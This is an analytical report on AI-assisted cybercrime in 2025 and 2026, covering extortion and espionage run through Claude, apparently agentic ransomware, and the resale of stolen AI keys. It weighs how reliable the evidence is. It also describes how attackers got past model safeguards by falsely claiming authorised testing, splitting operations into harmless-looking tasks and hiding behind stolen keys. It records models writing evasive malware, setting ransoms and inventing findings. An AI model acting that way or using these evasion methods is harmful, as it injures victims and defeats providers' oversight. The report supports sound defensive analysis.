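The $168 figure also leaves out everything a gang needs besides computing: a way into the network, a working harness, someone to choose victims and negotiate, and a way to launder the money. The gang would also have to replace any accounts the provider closes. Above all, an anonymous customer cannot buy GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off for $168. A gang using a stolen key might pay less, but the account's safeguards would still apply.

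Computing was already cheap before the models were good enough to finish an attack. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and Opus 4.6 got only halfway through on average. During 2026, models became able to complete more of an attack for the same money.

### Tests and recorded attacks

Epoch AI reports that sceptics have questioned whether results like these translate directly into crime, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to treating a benchmark score as a prediction of harm. But the launch may have been uneventful because GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

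In early November the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. They were working faster, at lower cost and against more targets, but the agency did not describe anything like the original research that the Astra models carried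 out in Zero Energy.

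## Extortion and data theft carried out with Claude, 2025 and 2026

The NCSC's November statement described a trend, but Anthropic has published much more detail about individual operations because it investigates criminals and spies who misuse its Claude models. In August 2025 it reported on one person who had used Claude to extort organisations, and in November on an espionage campaign that it attributes to the Chinese state. Its September 2026 report covers thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a name that several data-theft crews share. In each operation the attackers used Claude for much of the work of breaking in, and they stole data.

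### One operator and at least 17 organisations

An extortionist used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it, rather than locking the victims' files as a ransomware gang would. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign, which Anthropic labels GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin in the ransom notes, although Anthropic also mentions higher demands.

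The operator set the goal of making money and wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code that listed preferred methods, explained how to rank targets, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Who was attacked depended mostly on which vulnerable systems were found in scans of the internet. Anthropic later added that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, which staff use to reach a company's network from outside.

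The operator delegated most of the remaining work to Claude Code. It scanned for weak systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and wrote malware, which it revised when antivirus programs caught it. The operator also let Claude decide which data to copy, how much to demand and how to word the threat. Claude analysed the victim's financial records to set the ransom, and drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in it. DragonForce sells its affiliates a similar service.

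Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in this case, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, comparing the case with a more automated campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can take part in every stage while a person keeps telling it what to do next. But Anthropic did not publish how often the operator stepped in, so the case is weak evidence of autonomy.

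The operator's level of skill is also unclear. Jackson and colleagues describe someone with limited technical skills, whereas Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) refers to "a sophisticated cybercriminal". The instruction file supports Anthropic's description, since whoever wrote it knew a good deal about how intrusions work. Klein's main point was that one person had done what would otherwise have taken a team.

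Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and gave technical details to the authorities. It has not reported whether any victim paid. The bans could not recover the stolen data, and anyone who has it can continue the extortion without an AI model.

### An espionage campaign for comparison

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and confirms that a handful of intrusions succeeded. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers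 question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The group built a harness around Claude Code that split each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to separate Claude agents. The group's operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own approach. The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign.

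Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the use of stolen credentials on further systems, and decided which data to take and keep. In its shorter public account, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, compared with five to twenty minutes for the operator.

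The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent depends heavily on what counts as work. In those two examples, the operator spent only about three to six per cent as much time as Claude. But Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, which would miss anything the group did without it. The estimate also covers only tactical work, so it appears to leave out building the harness, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

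Klein thinks the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Lawfare points out that the framework took effort to build first, but then let one person do far more hacking. A gang planning many attacks could justify that effort more easily than one planning a single attack. By September 2026 a gang might not have needed to build its own framework, because publicly available ones reproduced much of the same structure, according to Anthropic.

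Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts questioned several parts of the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrate everyone else. The article also questions how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all standard and already detectable,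 and complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to search for. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately with organisations with which it has information-sharing agreements.

Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without a person directing them, though those agents ran with reduced safeguards. The low success rate is also a weak objection, because a handful of break-ins may be worthwhile for a spy agency if each attempt takes little of an operator's time.

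Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but noted that outsiders still did not know how often humans had intervened, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools. That information is needed to measure how much AI helped the attackers. The percentage of the work done by AI is not enough, because a model might do 90 per cent of an operation that older software could have done almost as quickly.

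Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was surprised that a Chinese state group used an American model, whose maker watches for misuse, instead of a private one. She suspects that the group wanted publicity, though this is speculation. The monitoring gives criminals a reason to avoid such models too, and most of them have no reason to want publicity.

In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The group appears to have passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Banning a Claude account would not have removed those teams from a victim's network, so the victims had to find and remove them.

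### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters has stolen data and extorted the data's owners since 2020. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, by the security company Sekoia and Beazley Security, describes it as a brand that several distinct clusters share. According to the paper, this is why the brand has survived the arrests of individual members. ShinyHunters resembles the loose criminal market that Europol describes, and it comes closer to the UN definition of an organised criminal group than a lone extortionist or a state spy agency does.

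Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including those of several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The affiliates used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic considers them part of the same operation, which it labels GTG-50014.

One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of authentication tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens can let attackers use a cloud service as a legitimate user without knowing the password (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*). Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

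The 34 hours cover the theft of the tokens but not the earlier break-in, for which Anthropic gives no time. The affiliate could reach 200 customers without 200 separate intrusions because the provider already held their data in one place. A stolen token does not necessarily lead to another break-in, since it may expire or the organisation may cancel it first.

The affiliates gave Claude general goals, such as using a particular credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. Claude then examined the systems, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and continued until the task was complete. If one approach failed, the operators told it to keep trying others. Anthropic adds that very often the operators may not have understood the network they were stealing from. In the cyber operations Anthropic describes, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

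Most of the intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials. One French-speaking operator ran an automated search of 1.8 million Android apps for secrets that developers had left in them. This search and a second one provided the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person. The affiliates also tricked employees by phone and email, and when they found a victim's AI keys, they sometimes used them to run further attacks.

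Claude's role in the other thefts is less clear. In an attack on a different software vendor, an affiliate took data from thousands of customer organisations, but Anthropic says only that Claude sped up reconnaissance and helped build tools for extracting the data. Thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, which they put on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another attack went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

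Some of the claims come from the criminals, who said they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers belonging to an energy company's customers. Sekoia found that breach figures publicised by ShinyHunters have repeatedly been higher than those the victims later confirmed, so such claims need separate evidence.

The attacker who stole from thousands of organisations also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of them. If that is true, the attacker extorted companies that also paid for their security work, and a provider could not have relied on a record of genuine security work to judge whether this customer was safe.

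Anthropic banned the accounts, added measures to detect the affiliates if they returned, and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to repair the damage.

### How the three operations differ

The table compares the operations as Anthropic describes them.

| | Extortionist, 2025 | Espionage group, 2025 | ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude | Accounts, with a false claim of authorised testing | Accounts, with a false claim of defensive testing | Accounts and some victims' keys |
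| Way into victims | Compromised VPNs and vulnerable systems | Weaknesses that Claude found | Mostly stolen or exposed credentials |
| Human decisions | Goal, preferred methods and target priorities | Targets and perhaps four to six approvals per campaign | Targets, broad goals and review of stolen data |
| Speed | At least 17 organisations in a month | One to four hours of Claude's work for a break-in, in one example | 2,100 sets of tokens in about 34 hours |
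| Damage | Theft of medical, financial and government data | A handful of confirmed intrusions | Theft from about 200 customers of one provider, and other large thefts |
| How it ended | Account bans | Account bans over ten days | Account bans and help for victims |

The rise from 17 organisations to about 200 comes mostly from the choice of victim, since a software provider gives a thief access to many companies at once. It is therefore poor evidence that the models improved. ShinyHunters has attacked widely used platforms for years, and Sekoia's history of the group includes earlier thefts through Snowflake and Salesforce, where many companies store data.

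The change in what attackers had to do themselves is better evidence. The extortionist of 2025 wrote down detailed methods, and the espionage group built a harness and approved each major step. The affiliates could give Claude a goal and let it work out how an unfamiliar network operated. An attacker therefore needs less knowledge after getting in, but the affiliates still had to find credentials, choose victims and turn the stolen data into money.

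The affiliates' speed also makes account bans less useful. In 2025 Anthropic took ten days to work out the full extent of the espionage campaign, banning accounts as it went. An affiliate who can empty a store of tokens in 34 hours may finish before even a much faster investigation does. In all three operations the bans came after the attackers had taken data. The bans probably prevented further thefts, but Anthropic cannot say how many, because it does not know what the attackers would have done next or which other models they could use.

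### The provider as the main witness

Almost everything the public knows about Claude's part in these operations comes from Anthropic, which can see requests and replies that outsiders cannot. But Anthropic sees only how Claude was used, so it may miss work that people did by hand or with another model. Its account of the ShinyHunters thefts does not name the victims, which makes the account harder to check independently.

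Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its reports. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused it of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would destroy open-source models, as reported in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. An account of a model that does the work of ten hackers can also advertise the model. But a company that sells AI to businesses has good reason to play down how often criminals get past its safeguards, and Anthropic admits in each of these reports that some did.

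The accounts may still be true despite these motives. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had invented results during the espionage campaign, which weakened the company's own main claim about autonomy. It also warned that the cases in its 2026 report were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A more serious problem is that nobody outside the company can verify the statement that agents did "nearly all of the work". Some of the evidence may also come from the agents' own reports, and Claude's reports were unreliable in 2025.

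Other evidence supports parts of the account. Beazley Security responded first-hand to a ShinyHunters compromise in 2026, which helps confirm that the group was active. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of theft that Anthropic, in the same document, attributes to a Russian espionage group. This is good evidence that the groups were real and carried out attacks, but it does not establish how much of the work Claude did. A victim may infer, as Hugging Face did, that AI agents are attacking, but still be unable to tell which model they use or how often a person intervenes.

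Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Shao's article and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* both take their figures for the token theft from Anthropic. CyberScoop added more in its earlier article on the espionage campaign, for which it questioned Klein about the work humans did and sought out critics.

### Whether AI has closed the gap with states

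In its September report, Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, so investigators can no longer judge who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it looks. As evidence, it cites separate criminals, a state spy and a political activist who all ran campaigns against several victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

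The best example is probably an activist who worked alone, using stolen API keys, to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and the attack succeeded against at least four websites. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from another target, including data on people's political opinions. This is a lot for one person to achieve, but the activist was not a beginner and had also built a custom scanning tool.

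In Anthropic's other cases, too, the people using AI already had some of the skill it supposedly replaced. Two Chinese undergraduates belonged to a team whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. One of them had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. The extortionist of 2025 knew enough to write detailed instructions. AI seems to have let these people do much more work than they could have done alone.

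The August 2025 report has better evidence that a criminal lacked skill. It describes someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and could not build or repair essential parts of it, such as the encryption, without Claude. But a state hacking team can do more than make a working product.

AI can make criminal groups far more capable, but they may still be well behind states, which also benefit from it. The Russian espionage group in the September report combined malware for computers and phones with access to the systems of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and used them to target Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Claude helped it rebuild malware automatically whenever security products detected it. The ShinyHunters affiliates, by contrast, mostly took whatever they could reach and sell.

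The claim about labor is therefore much stronger than the claim about skill, and it fits the NCSC's November finding that attacks were faster but showed no new abilities. Shao argues that when an attack takes little human effort, companies that were once not worth a skilled hacker's time become reasonable targets. A small company could face many more attacks even if no criminal ever becomes as capable as a state.

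These attacks did not require Anthropic's strongest models. In every cyber case in the September report, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos classes. Both 2025 campaigns took place before those classes existed. Opus 4.6 did worse than Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, but the affiliates could compensate with stolen credentials and a person to redirect the agents when they got stuck.

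Anthropic points to the additional safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which may well explain why it found no such misuse. But these models are also newer, so criminals may have had less opportunity to use them. Criminals may also have used them without Anthropic noticing. The models' absence from the report is encouraging, but it does not show what a group like the ShinyHunters affiliates would do with a Mythos model whose safeguards had failed.

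## Ransomware attacks by AI agents: JadePuffer and 3AM

The evidence about Claude's part in crime came almost entirely from its provider. In 2026, two security firms each concluded that AI had done much of the work in a ransomware attack. In July, the cloud security company Sysdig described an attacker it calls JadePuffer. In November, Bitdefender, which sells security software, described an attack on schools by an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM. Both firms worked from the victims' side, using traces of the attacks instead of an AI provider's records, so their findings offer a partial check on what providers report about themselves.

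### JadePuffer's two attacks

The first attack began on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, which had a publicly known flaw. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the attacker's agent searched this server for passwords and keys, then moved to a separate database server that Sysdig believes was the real target. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand and then deleted entire databases. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code that the agent sent during the attack.

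Sysdig found that the agent had created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to a comment in the agent's code, the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

The ransom might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the demand is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, which a model could easily have memorised in training. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Sysdig could not establish whether the operator had supplied the payment details or the model had made them up, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger.

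These failures fit the view of another security company, ZeroFox, that code written by autonomous agents is still unreliable and likely to lead to broken ransom demands. A gang that cannot collect the money or restore the files gains little from breaking in, because victims soon learn not to pay.

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that JadePuffer's operator attacked again within weeks, through the same Langflow server and with the same contact address in the ransom note. This time the agent tried to install a purpose-built ransomware program that targets about 180 types of file, including AI models and training data. The program protects its encryption keys in a way that lets the operator unlock the files later, which fixes the worst mistake of the first attack. When the installation failed, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts and found a workaround in less than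 five and a half minutes.

Sysdig found no evidence that data left the victim's systems in either attack. By contrast, the ShinyHunters affiliates' threats depended on the data they had stolen.

### Why Sysdig concluded that an agent was at work

Sysdig gives four main reasons, which differ a good deal in strength. One is that the attacker's code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step and which databases were worth the most. People seldom annotate commands they will use only once, but language models do so by default. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could still have been running it.

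The speed of the corrections is stronger evidence of an AI agent. At one point the attacker failed to log in to an account it had just created. It sent a working fix 31 seconds later, which deleted the account and created it again by a different method. Sysdig argues that a person would have needed much longer to diagnose the error and write the new code. An ordinary attack script can act just as quickly, but it can only try what its author has prepared, whereas JadePuffer repeatedly made corrections that fitted the particular failure.

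Sysdig also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the attacker came across ordinary written text on the target and reacted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This would rule out a simple scanning program, but not a person. Sysdig does not disclose the text or the reaction, so readers cannot check the claim.

The Bitcoin address is the weakest of the four, since Sysdig itself offers an explanation in which the operator chose it.

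The evidence as a whole is persuasive, because the attacker was too fast to be a person typing and too adaptable to be a fixed script. Sysdig published much of the code and the exact times of the login sequence, so other researchers can check a large part of the argument. Anthropic's public account of the 2025 espionage campaign gave Kevin Beaumont and other critics less to check.

Several details suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy set up to attract attackers, although Sysdig does not call it one. Sysdig describes the text on the target as "planted" and mentions that a stolen file ended up "inside the jail", a term for a confined environment. The attacker was also able to return to the same vulnerable server after the first report came out, when a real company would probably have repaired it. If the server was a decoy, the agent's progress there does not show how it would fare against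 a company that was trying to remove it.

### Who set the agent going

Sysdig described the attack as "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model, and news coverage such as Constantin (2026), *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, presented it as carried out without a human operator. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), which draws on a report by the security company NCC Group, argues that the attack was not fully autonomous, since people still chose the victim, deployed the agent and provided the infrastructure.

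The two accounts are compatible, because someone can make all of those decisions before the attack starts and then leave the keyboard. Sysdig likewise concludes in its second report that a human can point an agent at an environment and let it carry out the extortion. But there is little evidence about the human's role. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it cannot tell whether the operator named the database server, described a type of victim or just asked for money.

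The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's credentials that Sysdig never saw it find, which suggests that the operator did more than set a goal. If the operator supplied them, a person had already solved the hardest part of reaching the real target. The case for autonomy is stronger if the agent found them where Sysdig couldn't observe it. Either way, the model seems to have chosen and carried out most of the steps that Sysdig recorded, which is enough to count as an autonomous intrusion.

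Sysdig's claim to have found the first fully agentic ransomware has had little independent testing. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, attributes the claim to the company throughout, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* notes that most of what is known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig. Muncaster also quotes Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24, who thinks defenders should worry less about whether an attacker is "AI-powered", because the damage is the same, but expects agents to leave defenders less time to respond.

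Sysdig's broader conclusion, that ransomware no longer requires much skill, goes beyond its evidence, because Sysdig knows almost nothing about the operator, who may have been an expert. The purpose-built program in the second attack suggests someone with skill or money, although a model may have written that too.

### The 3AM attack on schools

In Bitdefender's *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu makes the more limited claim that the 3AM case was a hybrid, in which a person ran some parts of the intrusion and a model appears to have run others. Baciu distinguishes between a model that operates an intrusion itself, by choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting, and one that generates the malware or helps human engineers build their tools.

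The affiliate broke into a group of schools in the UK and linked their separate account systems to get from one school to the next. The affiliate used no new methods and, apart from the program that encrypted the files, relied mostly on tools that come with Windows, plus a handful of publicly available ones.

Bitdefender's main evidence is the timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, then a complete rewrite using a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite than over a small change, but across nine retries the delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker had altered.

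New tasks took longer to begin. Before the retries on 13 September, the attacker sent simpler commands two to sixteen minutes apart, which looks more like someone reading the output and deciding what to do next. Bitdefender therefore suspects that a person chose each task and a model dealt with the failures. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, summarises it the same way, with a human picking the objectives and an agent doing the repetitive work.

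The commands also looked like a model's work. The attacker labelled its output, numbered successive versions of a script and tried to contact the schools' backup software in a way that contradicted the manufacturer's documentation. Baciu regards this mistake as typical of writing from memory instead of looking things up. People make such mistakes too, so it is supporting evidence at best.

Nine retries is a small sample, and the delays are long enough that a person could have pasted each error message into a chatbot and pasted the suggested command back, which might easily take a minute. Bitdefender cannot rule this out, because it had no access to the machine the attacker was working from. If so, the model still worked out much of what to do, but a person was present for every step. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals let AI direct parts of a ransomware attack, but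 weaker evidence that they left it to work alone.

Baciu is careful to separate his interpretations from his findings. For example, he suggests that linking the schools' systems suited a model because the work is repetitive and the error messages show what to fix, but he calls this an interpretation. Sysdig makes the distinction less consistently in its reports. It warns that victims cannot restore encrypted AI models from backups as they can other files, and that rebuilding one can cost $75,000 to $500,000. But it also advises companies to keep offline copies of their models, which would solve much of the problem.

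Both firms sell products that detect attacks like these, so they have a commercial reason to make the attacks sound new. This makes their predictions less trustworthy than the commands and timings they published, but it is not a reason to dismiss the cases.

### The missing model

Neither firm knows which model the attacker used or how they got access to it. JadePuffer's agent searched for keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, among others, but that does not show which model ran the agent. Clark points out that running the agent on stolen access would cost an attacker almost nothing, but does not claim that JadePuffer did so. In the 3AM case, Bitdefender cannot tell whether the model ran on the attacker's own computer or someone else's.

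Not knowing which models were used limits what the cases show about safeguards. If JadePuffer used a hosted model, its provider let through hundreds of harmful commands and either failed to notice or acted too late. But it may have used an open-weight model, which no provider monitors. Nobody can show that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company missed these attacks without establishing that its model was involved.

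For the same reason, the cases cannot confirm that a provider's monitoring works. They support Anthropic's account of the division of labor among the ShinyHunters affiliates, but they cannot be used to test Anthropic's stronger claim about how much of the work agents did.

It is also uncertain whether either attack needed a frontier model. JadePuffer exploited old weaknesses in neglected systems, and Clark concedes that none of its techniques were novel or sophisticated. A cheaper model might have done the same, as in the attacks the NCSC described in November. But the quick, accurate corrections suggest that the model was fairly capable.

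A provider could settle some of this by searching its records for the samples of the agent's code and the ransom note's contact address, both of which Sysdig has released. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection in a similar way. Finding nothing would be less informative, because the attacker might have used another company's model or a private copy.

As at Hugging Face, ordinary defences would have helped even if nobody had identified the model. Patching the known Langflow flaw would have blocked JadePuffer's entry, and keeping the database's administrator account off the open internet would have protected the real target. Baciu notes that new links between separate account systems are rare, so schools could set an alert for them without much extra work.

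### What the 84 per cent figure counts

Two reconstructed attacks cannot show how common such attacks are. The 84% in CBS News' October 2026 article *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from an annual survey by Semperis (2026), a company that sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*.

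The survey therefore recorded victims' beliefs rather than investigators' findings. It also counted victims more directly than attacks. CBS News writes in its headline that criminals used AI in 84 per cent of all attacks, but in the article that they used it in attacks on 84 per cent of the surveyed victims. The two shares could differ widely, since 69 per cent of the organisations had been hit several times within a year.

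The summary of Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes the "linked" attacks as having "weaponized AI in some way", but does not define the phrase. A respondent might reasonably include a well-written phishing email or a faked voice on the phone. Only 40 per cent reported an "AI-based" attack, a term the summary also leaves undefined, and 44 per cent said that attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI systems.

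Those two figures add up to 84. That may be a coincidence, or the headline number may be their sum. If it is, more than half of it consists of attacks on a victim's AI, which attackers can carry out without using AI themselves.

Most victims would also struggle to recognise an AI agent. Bitdefender had the attacker's commands and the time of each one but still could not tell whether software or a person was passing them on, and a victim's IT staff are unlikely to know more.

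Other surveys from 2026 produced quite different figures because they asked different questions. Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 65 per cent of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, does not believe that AI has fundamentally changed ransomware, but in Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* he credits it with improving the attacks that come first, such as phishing and password theft. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers malicious breaches of all kinds, and most of the AI use it found was deepfake impersonation and malware. A criminal can use a deepfake or AI-written malware and still carry out every step of the break-in by hand.

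A year earlier, a paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security had claimed a similar figure, that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reports that security experts objected that hype and sponsored research were distorting the picture.

People who respond to attacks have described attacks by AI agents as much rarer. In October 2025 they told Axios that most cases of criminals using AI were still outliers (*AI ransomware attacks are coming*, 2025). TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company Malwarebytes found that intrusions by people at a keyboard "still dominated" in 2025. Both assessments predate JadePuffer, and investigators may have overlooked agents they were not yet looking for.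 But Bitdefender, which had analysed about 700,000 security incidents for an earlier study, described the school attack in November 2026 as the first case of its kind that it had investigated.

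## The trade in stolen AI accounts and keys

JadePuffer's agent searched its victim's server for keys to several AI services, and Sysdig could not tell whether the agent was running on stolen access. Anthropic reports that multiple criminal groups now pursue only AI access. A thief can sell a key or use it to run a model at the owner's expense, and the thief's activity appears under the owner's name.

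Criminals running an autonomous intrusion may value a stolen key more for its owner's name than for the free computing. A ransomware gang could easily pay $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. But a gang that opens its own account gives the provider payment details and a history to investigate, and has to start again after a ban. If the gang uses a stolen key, the provider's records lead to an innocent customer.

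### What the thefts cost

According to Sysdig, LLMjacking emerged in May 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, published later that year, estimated that a thief running a leading model such as Claude 3 Opus could cost the victim more than $100,000 a day.

Victims have since received bills of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), charges in some of these incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thieves' access. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

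Companies that don't use AI can also be victims. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several of the incidents the thieves themselves activated AI services that the organisation had never used on its cloud account. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. This is sensible even when the bill is small, because whoever activated the service already has considerable control of the account.

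### Pooled keys at $60 a month

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has begun to see criminals divide the work, with some obtaining access and others making money from it. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests through them. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes one that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google linked this service to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left a victim with costs of nearly $1 million. Google believes the service needs stolen keys to make a profit.

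Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls such services "transfer stations" and found that they can handle tens of millions of requests a day. It attributes the demand to the high price of frontier models and to rules that keep them out of some regions. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller of Claude whose operators accidentally revealed that they had almost 900 active users. If each user paid $60 a month, the reseller would take in about $54,000 monthly, and the $1 million lost by the victim in the Google case would equal more than a year and a half of that income. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different services, but victims probably lose far more than resellers earn.

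Pooling also makes access more dependable. Anthropic describes resellers who add new stolen keys as the old ones run out, so a subscriber may not notice when an owner cancels a key. With only one stolen key, an attacker could lose access partway through an intrusion that takes hours or days.

The size of this market is a poor guide to how many intrusions it supports. Many customers may just want a cheap chatbot or coding assistant, and the security company Red Sky Alliance notes that some don't know the computing behind their subscription is stolen. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warns that stolen access could bring "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The bills and prices make that plausible, but they don't show what buyers did with the models.

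Amazon has evidence that thieves use AI agents to look for more keys. Its decoy servers recorded a campaign in which agents searched AI applications for stored keys, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) describes a separate case in which an agent carried out 94 steps of an intrusion on a decoy in 12.7 minutes and tried to obtain keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Amazon's decoys recorded about 689,000 attempts to exploit AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. This ninefold rise is weak evidence of how many real keys thieves obtained, because the decoys are built to attract attempts and one automated campaign can make a great many.

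### A month on other people's keys

The best evidence that stolen keys are used in real intrusions comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. A lone activist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist then combined the stolen data with older leaks and published a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

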